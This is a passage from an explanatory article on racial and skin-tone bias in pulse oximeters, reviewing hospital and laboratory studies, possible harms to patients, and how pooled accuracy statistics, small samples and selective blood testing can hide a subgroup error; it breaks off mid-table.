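The 95% confidence intervals for Black and white patients do not overlap in either set. The older records predate COVID-19, so the disease can't explain the difference there. In the Michigan data, the gap hardly changed when the team adjusted for age, sex and a score for heart and circulatory function. It also remained when they left out patients with diabetes or raised blood levels of carbon monoxide.

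However, these percentages depend on how ill the patients are as well as on the oximeter. Suppose two wards have identical oximeters, which show 92 to 96% for one in five patients whose SaO2 is below 88%. The healthier ward has 50 patients below 88%, and the sicker ward has 100. If another 500 patients in each ward correctly show 92 to 96%, the share of readings in that range that are misleading is 10 in 510, or 2%, in the healthier ward and 20 in 520, or nearly 4%, in the sicker one. The Michigan team adjusted for the circulation but not the lungs, so the adjustment may not have removed this effect entirely. The false negative rate avoids the problem because it is the share of misses among only the patients who are short of oxygen.

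### Why doctors listened this time

Sjoding also thinks the older papers made the error look harmless, because it was clearest at very low saturations. But he told Bridge Michigan that the difference between 88% and 92% greatly affects what he does for a patient. His team therefore asked how often a reassuring reading was dangerously wrong.

Jubran and Tobin had asked much the same question in 1990, so the question alone cannot explain the response. They had 54 patients, while the Michigan team had records from about 10,000. The timing was also different. People were buying oximeters at drugstores to watch for COVID-19, and the Black Lives Matter movement had drawn attention to unequal treatment. Sjoding says readers were "primed" to understand the result.

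The study had also become easier to repeat, a change that gets less attention but may have mattered as much. In 1990, a skeptical researcher would have had to recruit patients and draw their blood, but by 2020 they could search another hospital's records. In their systematic review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024) found 18 studies based on existing clinical records by March 2023, the same number as prospective studies of patients since 1985. According to Sjoding, manufacturers at first stood by their products and looked for flaws in the Michigan letter, and the repeat studies took some of the pressure off his team.

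Some later studies found less than a threefold difference. Bridge Michigan reports that the rates of hidden hypoxemia among military veterans were 19.6% for Black patients and 15.6% for white patients. Among patients about to go on a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, the rates were 21.5% and 10.2%.

### Delayed treatment, organ damage and deaths

A misleading oximeter reading can harm a patient by delaying treatment. Researchers could look for such delays in COVID-19 patients because doctors decided who should receive dexamethasone and remdesivir partly by whether oxygen saturation had fallen below 94%. An oximeter that read too high could therefore delay these drugs.

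Ashraf Fawzy of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues examined this in 2022 using 32,282 pairs of measurements from 1,216 patients, as described in ACP Hospitalist's *Pulse ox less accurate in non-White patients, affects COVID-19 treatment* (2022). They then used a statistical model to estimate the true saturation of more than 6,600 other patients. Over a quarter of these patients had probably qualified for treatment before an oximeter showed it. According to Respiratory Therapy, Black patients were 29% less likely than white patients to have their eligibility recognized, and Hispanic patients were 23% less likely.

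Those delays were estimates from a model. A year later, in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2023) used records from 186 hospitals to see when patients actually got the drugs. Among patients with an SaO2 below 94%, they compared those whose oximeter also read below 94% with those whose oximeter read 94% or higher. Black patients had 46% higher odds than white patients of having their low saturation missed by the oximeter. Patients whose low saturation was missed received their first drug after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for the others.

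The 48-minute delay was short, but the study included only patients who had a blood test, which could alert doctors to the problem. Patients with the same error and no blood test may have waited much longer. The missed patients also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to the hospital within 30 days. A 48-minute delay seems unlikely to explain this, and the result seems to rest on only about 75 readmissions. Deaths were, if anything, less common among the missed patients, but the difference was not significant.

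*Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer*, a British study, covered 748 adults with COVID-19 at the time they moved to intensive care. Oximeter readings were similar across ethnic groups, but the median saturation in arterial blood was 94.4% in white patients, 93.0% in Black and mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian and Pakistani patients. Breathing rate, a sign of illness that does not depend on an oximeter, also differed. White patients took 26 breaths a minute on average, and the other two groups took 30 or 31. This is what one would expect if doctors had waited for the same oximeter reading in every group while some patients were already sicker. Coming to the hospital later in the illness could also explain the faster breathing, but not why similar oximeter readings went with different blood values.

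The evidence on organ damage and death comes from larger studies with a less informative comparison. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021) used the first blood test from each of 87,971 hospital stays. It defined hidden hypoxemia as an oximeter reading of at least 88% when SaO2 was below 88%. About 7% of Black patients and 5% of white patients had it. Among Black patients, about 21% of those with hidden hypoxemia died in the hospital, compared with 15% of those without it. Among white patients, the figures were 26% and 15%. Patients with hidden hypoxemia also had worse organ failure scores a day later.

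In 2022, Henry and colleagues found a similar link with deaths. According to Al-Halawani and colleagues' summary, the study covered 26,603 intensive-care patients, and hidden hypoxemia occurred in 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients.

Everyone in Wong's comparison group had an SaO2 of at least 88%, so the study compared patients who were short of oxygen with patients who were not. Low oxygen is dangerous whether or not an oximeter detects it, so these results don't show that oximeter errors caused the deaths. To isolate the effect of a miss, researchers need to compare patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed with equally ill patients whose low oxygen it detected. Fawzy's 2023 study comes closer to this and found no extra deaths. Even in that study, the missed patients probably had slightly higher oxygen on average, because a patient at 93% is more likely than one at 85%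 to get a reading of 94 or more.

Illness can also cause the error. When a patient is in shock, little blood reaches the fingers, which makes oximeter readings less accurate, and shock is often fatal. In Wong's data, patients with hidden hypoxemia already had higher creatinine and lactate, signs of kidney trouble and poor oxygen supply, before the blood test that revealed it. They may have been sicker from the start, or unnoticed low oxygen may have already damaged their organs. Wong and colleagues consider both plausible and note that they did not design the study to determine cause. A trial in which some wards used more accurate oximeters than others could distinguish these explanations.

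There is therefore a fairly good case that the error delays some treatment. Given how doctors use the readings, it is plausible that the error also kills patients, but nobody can use these studies to work out how many.

### The manufacturer's reply

Masimo, a large maker of oximeters, answered with data from its own laboratory. Steven Barker and William Wilson, its chief science officer and chief medical officer, wrote *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, using data from earlier tests in which 39 Black and 36 white volunteers breathed air with less and less oxygen. Across 7,183 pairs of measurements, the oximeter read 0.20 points too low on average in Black volunteers and 0.05 points too low in white volunteers. Hidden hypoxemia, by the Michigan definition, occurred in two pairs from white volunteers and in none from Black volunteers.

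Barker and Wilson's jobs are a reason for caution, but their data are still useful evidence. Even if all the scatter in the readings came from lasting differences between people, the 95% margin on the gap would be about 0.6 points, so a gap of more than half a point is unlikely for this sensor in healthy volunteers like these. They attribute the result to the company's signal processing and to calibration on nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people.

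Other tests of Masimo oximeters have been less favorable. Barker and Wilson cite the 2017 study of infants with low oxygen, which found a gap between dark and light skin of 1.4 points on a Masimo device and 2.4 points on a competitor's. Neither gap was statistically significant because the study included so few infants. In Pologe and colleagues' test of lasers, a different Masimo model had a gap of 0.8 points and read too high for both skin groups. The model, sensor and test procedure can evidently matter more than skin color.

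Healthy volunteers also have good circulation and lie still. Sjoding suspects that a small difference in healthy people becomes larger when patients are ill, which would explain why a laboratory study could find little or no difference while hospital records show a clear one. Barker and Wilson acknowledge that their test conditions did not reflect those of actual patients and call for studies in the critically ill.

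### Weaknesses of the hospital records

Barker and Wilson objected to the studies that followed the Michigan letter. One of their objections was that most of the studies did not say which oximeters the hospitals used, so a few bad models could produce a gap that people attribute to oximeters in general. Martin and colleagues found that only three of the 18 studies based on records named the make.

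The delay between the two measurements was another problem. The Michigan team accepted up to ten minutes and some researchers accepted up to half an hour, while the international standard for testing oximeters allows no more than 30 seconds. If a patient's saturation falls from 94% to 87% during the delay, the pair counts as hidden hypoxemia even though both measurements were right. This inflates the rates of hidden hypoxemia for patients of all races. It would create a racial gap only if Black patients' saturation changed faster, or if staff timed their blood tests differently.

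The records also contain no measurement of skin tone. Researchers used patients' self-reported race, and people who call themselves Black vary widely in skin tone. Of the 44 studies in the 2024 review, only about a quarter measured skin tone, and those covered about 1% of all participants. Mixing many tones within a racial group makes the effect of pigment look smaller than it is. But race is also correlated with differences in illness and care, which could make the effect look larger. Physicians at Baylor College of Medicine point out that the racial gap changes over time, which would be unexpected if a fixed skin tone were the only cause.

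Studies also used different definitions of hidden hypoxemia. Martin and colleagues counted at least five, and the choice greatly affects the measured rate. In Fawzy's 2023 study, 18.3% of Black patients and 13.0% of white patients had at least one episode during their stay. As a share of all paired measurements, the rates were only 4.9% and 3.5%. Either way the ratio is 1.4, less than half of what the Michigan hospital's records showed. The widely repeated claim that oximeters miss low oxygen three times as often in Black patients is therefore accurate for the data in the 2020 letter but does not hold for oximeters in general.

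These objections apply less to the older prospective studies, in which researchers chose the devices and timed the samples. Half of those 18 studies found no error related to skin tone. But the largest of them, with 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, had only one person in its dark-skinned group. Researchers still needed studies with simultaneous measurements, known skin tones and enough dark-skinned patients, and teams on both sides of the Atlantic started them in 2022.

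### EquiOx and EXAKT

EquiOx took place in the intensive care units of a public hospital in San Francisco between 2022 and 2024. Staff collected 1,760 pairs of simultaneous measurements from 631 patients. They graded each patient's skin against a color scale and measured it with a spectrophotometer, which records how much light of each color the skin reflects. About 14% of the patients had dark skin. The results appear in the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment*.

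The oximeters mostly read too low, with a median error of −1.7 points. The error was negative in every skin group but closer to zero in patients with darker skin. After adjustment, the difference between dark and light skin was 0.5 points. Someone who looked only at the average could conclude that the devices were safe, or even that they worked better on dark skin.

However, averages are a poor guide to these errors. Half of the errors were between −2.8 and −0.5 points. If the errors were normally distributed, that would imply an ARMS of about 2.4, but it was actually 3.9, so some readings must have been much further off. One reading in five was too high, and dark skin, Black race, low oxygen and weak blood flow in the finger all made this more likely. Falsely reassuring readings were therefore often most likely in the patients who most needed accurate ones.

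EXAKT, a British study, was larger and focused more on missed cases. Britain's National Health Service had sent fingertip oximeters to people with COVID-19 so they could monitor their oxygen at home. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested the five models on 903 ventilated patients in 24 intensive care units. They deliberately recruited more dark-skinned patients than a random sample would include. Just before a routine blood draw, staff clipped two study oximeters onto fingers of the same hand and noted the readings. This gave 11,018 pairs of measurements. A government research body funded the work, and the researchers reported no financial ties to companies with an interest in the results.

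The researchers measured skin tone on the back of the hand and expressed it as an angle calculated from how light and how yellow the skin is. The angle was 46° for a typical light-skinned patient in the study and −44° for a typical dark-skinned patient. At the same SaO2, all five models read higher on dark skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on average.

Like the San Francisco oximeters, these devices read too low when the blood was well supplied with oxygen, so the upward shift on dark skin made the readings more accurate. At low saturations they read too high, and the same shift made this dangerous error worse. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. Dark-skinned patients have fewer false alarms but more missed cases of low oxygen.

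Under British guidance, people at home were to seek medical help if their oximeter showed 94% or less. The researchers estimated how often each model would show more than 94% for patients whose SaO2 was 92% or below. This false negative rate ranged from 7.6 to 62.2% for dark-skinned patients and from 1.2 to 26.9% for light-skinned patients, depending on the model. Within a model, the rate was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark-skinned patients. A shift of about one point can have such a large effect because many patients are close to the threshold.

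The choice of model also made a large difference. A light-skinned patient with the worst of the five oximeters was more likely to get a falsely reassuring reading than a dark-skinned patient with the best one. Models that generally read low missed fewer cases of low oxygen but gave more false alarms.

EXAKT has its own limits. The researchers needed arterial blood, so they tested home devices on people in intensive care, whose fingers often have poor blood flow. That may have made the gap larger than it would be at home. Only 16% of the blood samples had an SaO2 of 92% or less, and fewer than 2% were below 88%, so the estimates of severe hidden hypoxemia are imprecise. The five models were also cheap, and the study did not assess the hospital monitors attached to the same patients.

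### Breathing events that go uncounted

In November 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported that the error may also affect sleep medicine. People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly during the night. A common scoring rule counts these events only if the oximeter shows a 4% drop in oxygen. Ali Azarbarzin and his colleagues checked what share of the events visible in the airflow met this rule. The share was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one large study population and 20% lower in another, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026).

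An error that grows as oxygen falls could cause this, whereas a constant error would cancel out when one reading is subtracted from another. Suppose a sleeper's SaO2 drops from 96% to 92%, and the oximeter is right at 96% but reads 1 point too high at 92%. The display drops by only 3 points, so the event does not count. Oximeters showed this kind of error in Bickler's volunteers.

The researchers had no arterial blood samples to check this, so the same breathing events may really have lowered oxygen less in Black participants. But they could also measure how the heart responded to each event, and severity scores based on heart rate showed no similar racial difference. In Black participants, the heart-rate scores were associated with later heart disease or death in both populations, while the oxygen-based scores showed no significant association. These results make an oximeter error more likely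 than a real difference in disease, though they are weaker evidence than a blood test would be.

### Why the estimates differ

*The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (Shi, Goodall and colleagues, 2022), published before the two newer studies, combined results from 32 studies and 54 oximeters. On average, the devices read 1.11 points too high on dark skin and 0.35 points too low on light skin. When the studies grouped people by race instead, the average errors were 1.52 points for Black participants and 0.55 for white participants. The table compares these gaps with those from the other studies.

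| Study | People tested | Grouped by | Gap in average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | mostly hospital patients | skin pigment | about 1.5 points |
| Shi and colleagues | mostly hospital patients | race | about 1.0 point |
| *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* | healthy volunteers | race | −0.15 points |
| Fawzy and colleagues | COVID-19 patients | race | 0.9 points |
| EquiOx | intensive-care patients | skin pigment | 0.5 points |
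| EXAKT | ventilated patients | skin pigment | 0.6 to 1.5 points |

Apart from Masimo's result, these gaps are all positive and fairly close together. The gaps for the five models in EXAKT span almost a point, even though the same researchers tested them all with the same method, so differences between devices could account for most of the spread in the table. The oxygen levels of the people tested also matter. The median SaO2 in EXAKT was 96%, far above the levels at which Bickler found gaps of about 3 points.

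The estimates of missed cases vary much more, from 1.3 times as many among veterans to 7.1 times as many on one of the EXAKT models. Much of this variation arises because the studies counted different things. The Michigan team measured the share of reassuring readings that were wrong, while the EXAKT team measured the share of low-oxygen cases that the device missed. The teams also set different limits for "low" and "reassuring", and the Michigan team compared races while the EXAKT team compared skin tones far apart on the scale.

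It is settled that most oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin at the same true saturation. The evidence no longer depends on using race as a stand-in for skin color, or on hospital records that loosely match the times of oximeter readings and blood tests. In hospital patients, the average gap is usually between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. It grows as oxygen falls, and it causes more missed cases of low oxygen among people with dark skin. How many patients it has harmed is unknown.

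It is also unclear which current hospital oximeters are nearly free of the error. Martin and colleagues warn against applying their figures to hospital-grade devices, and a good result for one company's sensor in healthy volunteers does not show how that sensor performs in intensive care. To buy the model with the smallest gap, a hospital would need results for each device from patients with measured skin tones.

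## How pooled accuracy figures hide an error in a subgroup

The 2017 international standard for oximeters used a single number to measure accuracy, the ARMS pooled across all test subjects. That number can look good even when the readings for one group are quite inaccurate. The reasons are arithmetical and easiest to see in invented examples with round numbers.

### Two groups in one average

Suppose a laboratory tests an oximeter on ten volunteers, eight with light skin and two with dark skin, and takes the same number of readings from each. On light skin the readings are right on average, and on dark skin they are 3 points too high. In both groups the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The ARMS is then:

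Light skin: √(0² + 2²) = 2.0

Dark skin: √(3² + 2²) = 3.6

All ten: √(0.8 × 2.0² + 0.2 × 3.6²) = 2.4

*The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* (Leeb, Auchus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a limit of 3 for ordinary finger clips and that the 2017 standard set a limit of 4. The invented oximeter meets both limits, but it would fail the FDA limit if all ten volunteers had dark skin.

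If s is the random error, b the bias on dark skin and p the share of readings that come from dark-skinned volunteers, the formula becomes

Pooled ARMS = √(s² + p × b²)

The bias therefore counts only in proportion to the size of the affected group. The same dilution affects any average over unequal groups, including an AI system's score on a mixed set of tasks. Solving the formula for b gives the largest bias on dark skin that would still pass, again assuming a random error of 2 points and no bias on light skin.

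| Share of readings from dark skin | Largest bias that passes a limit of 3 | Largest bias that passes a limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.1 points | 11.0 points |
| 20% | 5.0 points | 7.7 points |
| 50% | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 100% | 2.2 points | 3.5 points |

Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers makes the test stricter, but with five volunteers from each group, the hypothetical oximeter still passes with an ARMS of 2.9.

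A manufacturer could also use the more balanced sample to improve the calibration curve. Lowering every reading by 1.5 points would make the average error zero and reduce the pooled ARMS to 2.5. The oximeter would then read 1.5 points too low on light skin and 1.5 points too high on dark skin. The ARMS within each group would also be 2.5, because squaring an error removes its sign, so publishing a separate ARMS for each group would not reveal the 3-point gap. To show the gap, the manufacturer has to report each group's average error with its sign. The difference between those averages is called the differential bias, and the newest edition of the standard, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), requires manufacturers to determine it.

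Real oximeters show a pattern similar to the invented one's. Leeb and colleagues tested 11 fingertip models on 34 healthy volunteers, whom they split into thirds by measured skin tone. One model, the Masimo MightySat, had a pooled bias of 0.7 points and a pooled ARMS of 2.1. The published figures for each skin group and saturation range imply a bias of about 0.2 points and an ARMS of about 1.7 in the lightest third, compared with about 2.5 and 3.0 in the darkest. The darkest third supplied only 57 of the 329 measurement pairs, so it had little influence on the pooled figures. It included at most ten people, so these estimates are rough.

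Many oximeters fail the pooled limit, mainly those whose readings scatter widely. In Leeb's test, five of the 11 models had an ARMS above 3, as did 12 of 34 in a larger comparison, *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*. The five that failed in Leeb's test had standard deviations of 2.9 points or more, while the six that passed had 2.3 or less. Two of the five had almost no average error. For ten of the 11 models (the abstract says nine), the ARMS was higher in the darkest third than in the lightest third.

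Reviews that pool many studies show that ARMS can change little when bias differs. In the figures that Shi and colleagues pooled, the average error differed by about 1.5 points between dark and light skin, but the ARMS was 1.88 for dark skin and 1.53 for light skin, both well within the limits. Another review, *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, found the highest ARMS (4.71) for medium skin, which had the smallest average error (0.27 points). In the EXAKT study, neither ARMS nor bias reflected how much more often the oximeters missed low oxygen in dark-skinned patients.

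### Too few people to detect a gap

Reporting results by group helps only if the groups are large enough. In the invented test, the average for dark skin depends on two people, and people's errors differ for many reasons besides pigment. Suppose each person's lasting error varies around the group average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that the true gap between the groups is also 1.5 points. With eight volunteers in one group and two in the other, the standard error of the measured gap, its typical distance from the true gap, is

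1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/2) = 1.19 points

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large in fewer than 5% of studies. Here the measured gap would have to exceed 1.96 × 1.19, or 2.3 points. Since the true gap is 1.5 points, researchers would detect it about a quarter of the time. If they also had to estimate the variation between people from the same ten volunteers, that would fall to about a fifth.

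Taking more readings per person would barely help. Twenty readings from each volunteer produce 200 pairs, but the study still includes only two dark-skinned people. An analyst who treats the 200 pairs as independent will make the opposite mistake and find statistically significant gaps that reflect the peculiarities of two people's fingers.

The table shows how the chance of detection depends on the number of people.

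| Light-skinned and dark-skinned volunteers | Margin of error on the gap | Chance of detecting a 1.5-point gap | Chance of detecting a 0.5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | ±2.3 points | 24% | 7% |
| 5 and 5 | ±1.9 points | 35% | 8% |
| 18 and 6 | ±1.4 points | 56% | 11% |
| 75 and 75 | ±0.5 points | nearly 100% | 53% |

Small groups of dark-skinned volunteers were normal under the testing rules in force since 2013. In *Comparative analysis of signal accuracy of three SpO2 monitors*, researchers enrolled 28 people and aimed for at least 15% with dark skin, as those rules required. They divided the volunteers between two experiments, one on movement and one on weak blood flow. If they recruited only the minimum of five dark-skinned people, each experiment had two or three. Of the eight laboratory studies in the 2024 review by Martin and colleagues, only three evaluated skin tone, so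 the other five could not compare skin groups at all.

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that recommends testing oximeters on at least 150 volunteers. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a trade group, called the number arbitrary and said it may exceed what is needed to calculate bias and ARMS, as Al-Faruque reports in *Stakeholders* (2025). The association preferred the 24 volunteers proposed for the new international standard. Its argument is reasonable for the pooled figures, because 24 people are enough for a rough estimate of an oximeter's average error, but they are too few for a reliable estimate of the gap between skin groups. If six of them have dark skin, the margin of error on the gap is about as large as the gap itself. The FDA draft divides its 150 volunteers into three skin-tone groups, so a comparison of the lightest and darkest groups would have about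 50 people on each side and a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

Hospital studies need even more people. The EXAKT team planned for 900 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 points between intermediate and dark skin. Each patient would be measured with two of the five models, which meant about 360 patients per model.

### How "not significant" became "no difference"

When a study is likely to miss a gap, finding none is weak evidence that none exists, but readers often take "no significant difference" to mean that there is no difference. If ten teams each ran the test with eight light-skinned and two dark-skinned volunteers, and the true gap was 1.5 points every time, on average two or three teams would find a significant difference and the rest would not. Someone who counted the results would conclude that most of the evidence is against a gap.

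Averaging the ten measured gaps would shrink the standard error from 1.19 to 0.38 points, and the combined study would detect the gap about 98% of the time. If only the few papers with a significant result attracted attention, they would mislead readers. Each of those teams must have measured a gap of more than 2.3 points, which is larger than the true one.

Combining studies works only if researchers publish the average error for each group. Shi and colleagues found 15 studies that reported on skin pigmentation, but had to leave seven, with 503 participants, out of their calculation because the average errors by skin group were missing. Some researchers had published only the result of a significance test, although their measurements could have helped to settle the question.

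Specialists make this mistake too. Leeb and colleagues cite Bothma's 1996 study as reporting that skin pigment had no effect on oximeters, but the study had no light-skinned group for comparison.

### Small shifts near a threshold

Adding a shift of 1.5 points to a random error of 2 points raises the ARMS only from 2.0 to 2.5. The shift has a much larger effect on decisions, because doctors and patients act when a reading crosses a threshold.

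Suppose a patient with an SaO2 of 91% will seek help only if the oximeter shows 94% or less. Without bias, a misleading reading needs a random error of more than 3 points, or 1.5 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, this happens 7% of the time. An upward bias of 1.5 points more than triples that rate, to 23%, because a random error of more than 1.5 points is then enough.

| True saturation | Reading above 94%, no bias | Reading above 94%, bias of 1.5 points | Extra misses per 100 readings |
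|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1 |
| 90% | 2.3% | 10.6% | 8 |
| 91% | 6.7% | 22.7% | 16 |
| 92% | 15.9% | 40.1% | 24 |

The ratio between the two rates falls from about 9 at a saturation of 88% to 2.5 at 92%, although the oximeter and its bias are the same in every row. Two studies of identical devices could therefore report very different ratios just because one included sicker patients. The ratio also depends on the random error. If that error were only 1 point, the miss rate at 91% would be 0.1% in one group and 6.7% in the other, a factor of about 50. This more precise oximeter would have a worse ratio even though it missed fewer cases in both groups, so readers need the miss rates as well as the ratio.

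An oximeter that reads too high also raises fewer false alarms, which can make its overall accuracy look better. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with a true saturation of 91% and 500 with a true saturation of 96%, and treats a reading of 94% or less as a warning. An unbiased oximeter misses 7 of the first 100 and raises false alarms for 79 of the others, so it is wrong about 86 patients. An oximeter that reads 1.5 points too high misses 23 and raises 20 false alarms, so it is wrong about 43. The share of patients classified correctly rises from 86% to 93%, while the number of missed cases more than triples. The accuracy figure hides this because it gives a missed case, which can leave a patient untreated, the same weight as a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary blood test.

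### Most readings come from the safe range

Most people whose oxygen is measured have enough of it, even in intensive care, so an error that grows as oxygen falls has little effect on an average over all readings. The next table combines the saturation distribution from the EXAKT study with hypothetical errors.

| True saturation | Share of blood samples in EXAKT | Invented bias |
|---|---|---|
| Above 94% | 67.6% | 0 points |
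| 93–94% | 16.6% | 1 point |
| 88–92% | 14.1% | 2 points |
| Below 88% | 1.7% | 4 points |

The average bias over all these samples is only half a point. With a random error of 2 points, the ARMS is 2.2, compared with 2.0 for an oximeter with no bias. The 4-point error in the patients with the least oxygen hardly affects either figure.

The average can be even less informative when errors in opposite directions cancel out, as the EXAKT oximeters' errors do at high and low saturations. Martin and colleagues therefore had to estimate the error at each saturation level to see when it was dangerous.

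Laboratory studies that lower volunteers' oxygen partly avoid the problem. The FDA's draft recommends that at least 30% of the pairs come from each of three saturation ranges (70 to 80%, 80 to 90% and 90 to 100%). But pooling the ranges afterward again dilutes an error confined to one of them. In the 70 to 80% range, the MightySat read 4.0 points too high in the volunteers with the darkest skin. This result came from 16 of the 329 pairs, and leaving them out would lower the model's ARMS only from 2.1 to about 1.9.

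Readers of older studies often cannot tell whether an oximeter was tested at low saturations. Only 16 of the 32 studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed stated the range of SaO2. Eight of those covered a narrower range than the recommended 70 to 100%, in some cases only 90 to 100%.

### High correlation is not agreement

Researchers comparing a new instrument with an old one have often reported a different figure, the correlation coefficient r, which equals 1 when the paired readings lie exactly on a rising straight line. Bland and Altman (1986) explained why r is the wrong measure of agreement in one of the most cited papers in medical statistics, *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*. The readings can lie on such a line even if the new instrument always reads 5 points too high or shows exactly half the true value, so a systematic error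 that is the same for everyone has no effect on r.

They demonstrated this with two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Bland used both on 17 colleagues and relatives, whose results ranged from about 180 to 660 liters per minute. The correlation between the two meters was 0.94, which most readers would consider excellent. But for any one person, the smaller meter could read about 80 liters per minute lower or 76 higher than the larger one, which is too large a difference to accept when treating patients.

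The correlation also depends on who takes part. With the same meters, it was 0.94 for the whole group, but 0.88 among people who scored below 500 on the larger meter and 0.90 among those who scored above 500. The correlation is higher for the whole group because its wider range of true values makes the scatter look small by comparison.

An oximeter's correlation with blood tests depends partly on the range of saturations tested. If a laboratory spreads its volunteers' saturations evenly between 70 and 100%, an oximeter with a random error of 2 points and no bias will have a correlation of about 0.97. In intensive care, where half of the EXAKT samples were between 94 and 97%, the same oximeter would have a correlation of about 0.74. If the oximeter had a bias of 3 points in a fifth of the laboratory volunteers, its correlation there would fall from 0.974 to 0.966, a change too small to notice.

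Bland and Altman proposed subtracting one reading from the other and reporting the average difference and the range that contains about 95% of the differences. They called the ends of this range the limits of agreement. They also recommended plotting each difference against the average of the two readings, which can reveal an error that grows at one end of the scale. Many oximeter studies since then have reported their results this way.

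Bland and Altman's example of good agreement was a pulse oximeter, the Nellcor N-101. It read 0.42 points lower on average than an older type of oxygen monitor, with limits of agreement of −2.0 and 2.8 points. They wrote that doctors could confidently use it in place of the older monitor, but they did not divide the results by skin color. Better statistics do not solve the problem by themselves, because limits of agreement for a mixed group describe that mixture, just as a pooled ARMS does. In the invented test with eight light-skinned and two dark-skinned volunteers, the limits would run from about −4 to +5 points for the whole group, but from −1 to +7 for dark-skinned people alone.

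### The case against dividing the data

Dividing results into many subgroups can produce false alarms. If researchers test 20 subgroups of an instrument that works equally well for everyone, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. Combining age, sex, skin tone, finger size and saturation range quickly produces 20 subgroups. A manufacturer that had to respond to every such result would spend much of its time trying to correct errors that do not exist.

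The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* applied it to more than 10,000 data points from nine studies of one oximeter. Over the whole range of saturation, the difference between skin groups was significant at the 5% level but not at the corrected level of 1.25%. Only a difference of 0.28 points, at saturations between 70 and 80%, remained significant after the correction.

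Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real errors harder to detect. With 18 light-skinned and six dark-skinned volunteers, the chance of detecting a 1.5-point gap between the groups is 56% without the correction and 18% after correcting for 20 tests. Researchers who divide a small sample into many groups and then apply the correction will rarely detect a real error.

Such a severe correction is hard to justify for skin pigment. Researchers had already used earlier studies and a plausible optical mechanism to predict which group would have the error, its direction and the saturations at which it would be largest. They did not find the effect by searching through 20 characteristics, and one planned comparison can test their prediction. The objection is stronger when nobody has a reason to suspect a particular group, as is likely with a new instrument. Researchers then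 need to repeat the finding in different people before they can trust it.

The MightySat's 4.0-point error was the largest of the nine averages for that model, so it probably overstates the true error. Eight of the other ten models also read at least 1.5 points too high in the darkest-skinned third of volunteers when oxygen saturation was 70 to 80%. The error is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one device, but the models were tested on the same small pool of volunteers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

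Some gaps are also too small to matter, even if real. With enough data, a difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant. The 0.28-point gap occurred at saturations too low for it to change a patient's treatment. If the same gap existed at 91%, it would modestly raise the share of readings above 94%, from 6.7% to 8.7%.

Bland and Altman advised researchers to decide before a study how large a difference would affect treatment. This is a medical judgment, and the limit can be set too high. Martin and colleagues calculate that, at the saturations they studied, the FDA's draft criteria would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones. This is at the upper end of the differences they found in the five British home oximeters. In the threshold example above, a difference that large more than triples the missed cases at a saturation of 91%.

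## Why everyday use rarely exposes the error

A laboratory test on a few dozen volunteers can easily miss an error in a subgroup. Even after hospitals have used the oximeter for years on millions of patients, doctors may not notice that it reads too high on dark skin, because they rarely know a patient's true saturation.

### Few readings lead to a blood test

To check an oximeter reading, staff have to draw blood from an artery, usually at the wrist, and have it analyzed. This hurts more than an ordinary blood draw and takes time and money. Doctors therefore order the test when they have a reason to worry, and a reading of 96% removes one of the main reasons.

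Such checks were rare in American veterans' hospitals. Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022), in *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, studied general wards in more than 100 of these hospitals from 2013 to 2019. Black and white patients had about 54 million oximeter readings of 92% or more, but only 24,009, about one in 2,250, had a matching blood test within ten minutes. Those tests showed an SaO2 below 88% in 3,967 cases. That is fewer than six cases per hospital per year, including fewer than two in Black patients.

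Black patients, whose oximeter readings had the larger error, also had slightly fewer blood measurements, at 1.5 per 1,000 days of monitoring compared with 1.7 for white patients. Falsely high readings may be part of the reason. In the matched pairs, the median oximeter reading was 97% for Black patients and 95% for white patients, although the median SaO2 was about 94% for both.

### Verification bias

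Verification bias is the distortion that arises when an instrument's own reading decides which cases get checked against the reference standard. Let m be the true false negative rate, a the share of low readings that lead to a blood test, and b the share of normal readings that do. If nothing else influences the choice, the miss rate among the tested patients is

Recorded miss rate = (m × b) / (m × b + (1 − m) × a)

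If doctors tested everyone, or a random sample, a and b would be equal and the formula would give m.

Suppose a hospital treats 100 dark-skinned and 100 light-skinned patients who are all short of oxygen. The oximeter misses 30 in the first group and 10 in the second. Doctors order a blood test after 80% of low readings and 5% of normal ones. On average, this happens:

| | Dark skin | Light skin |
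|---|---|---|
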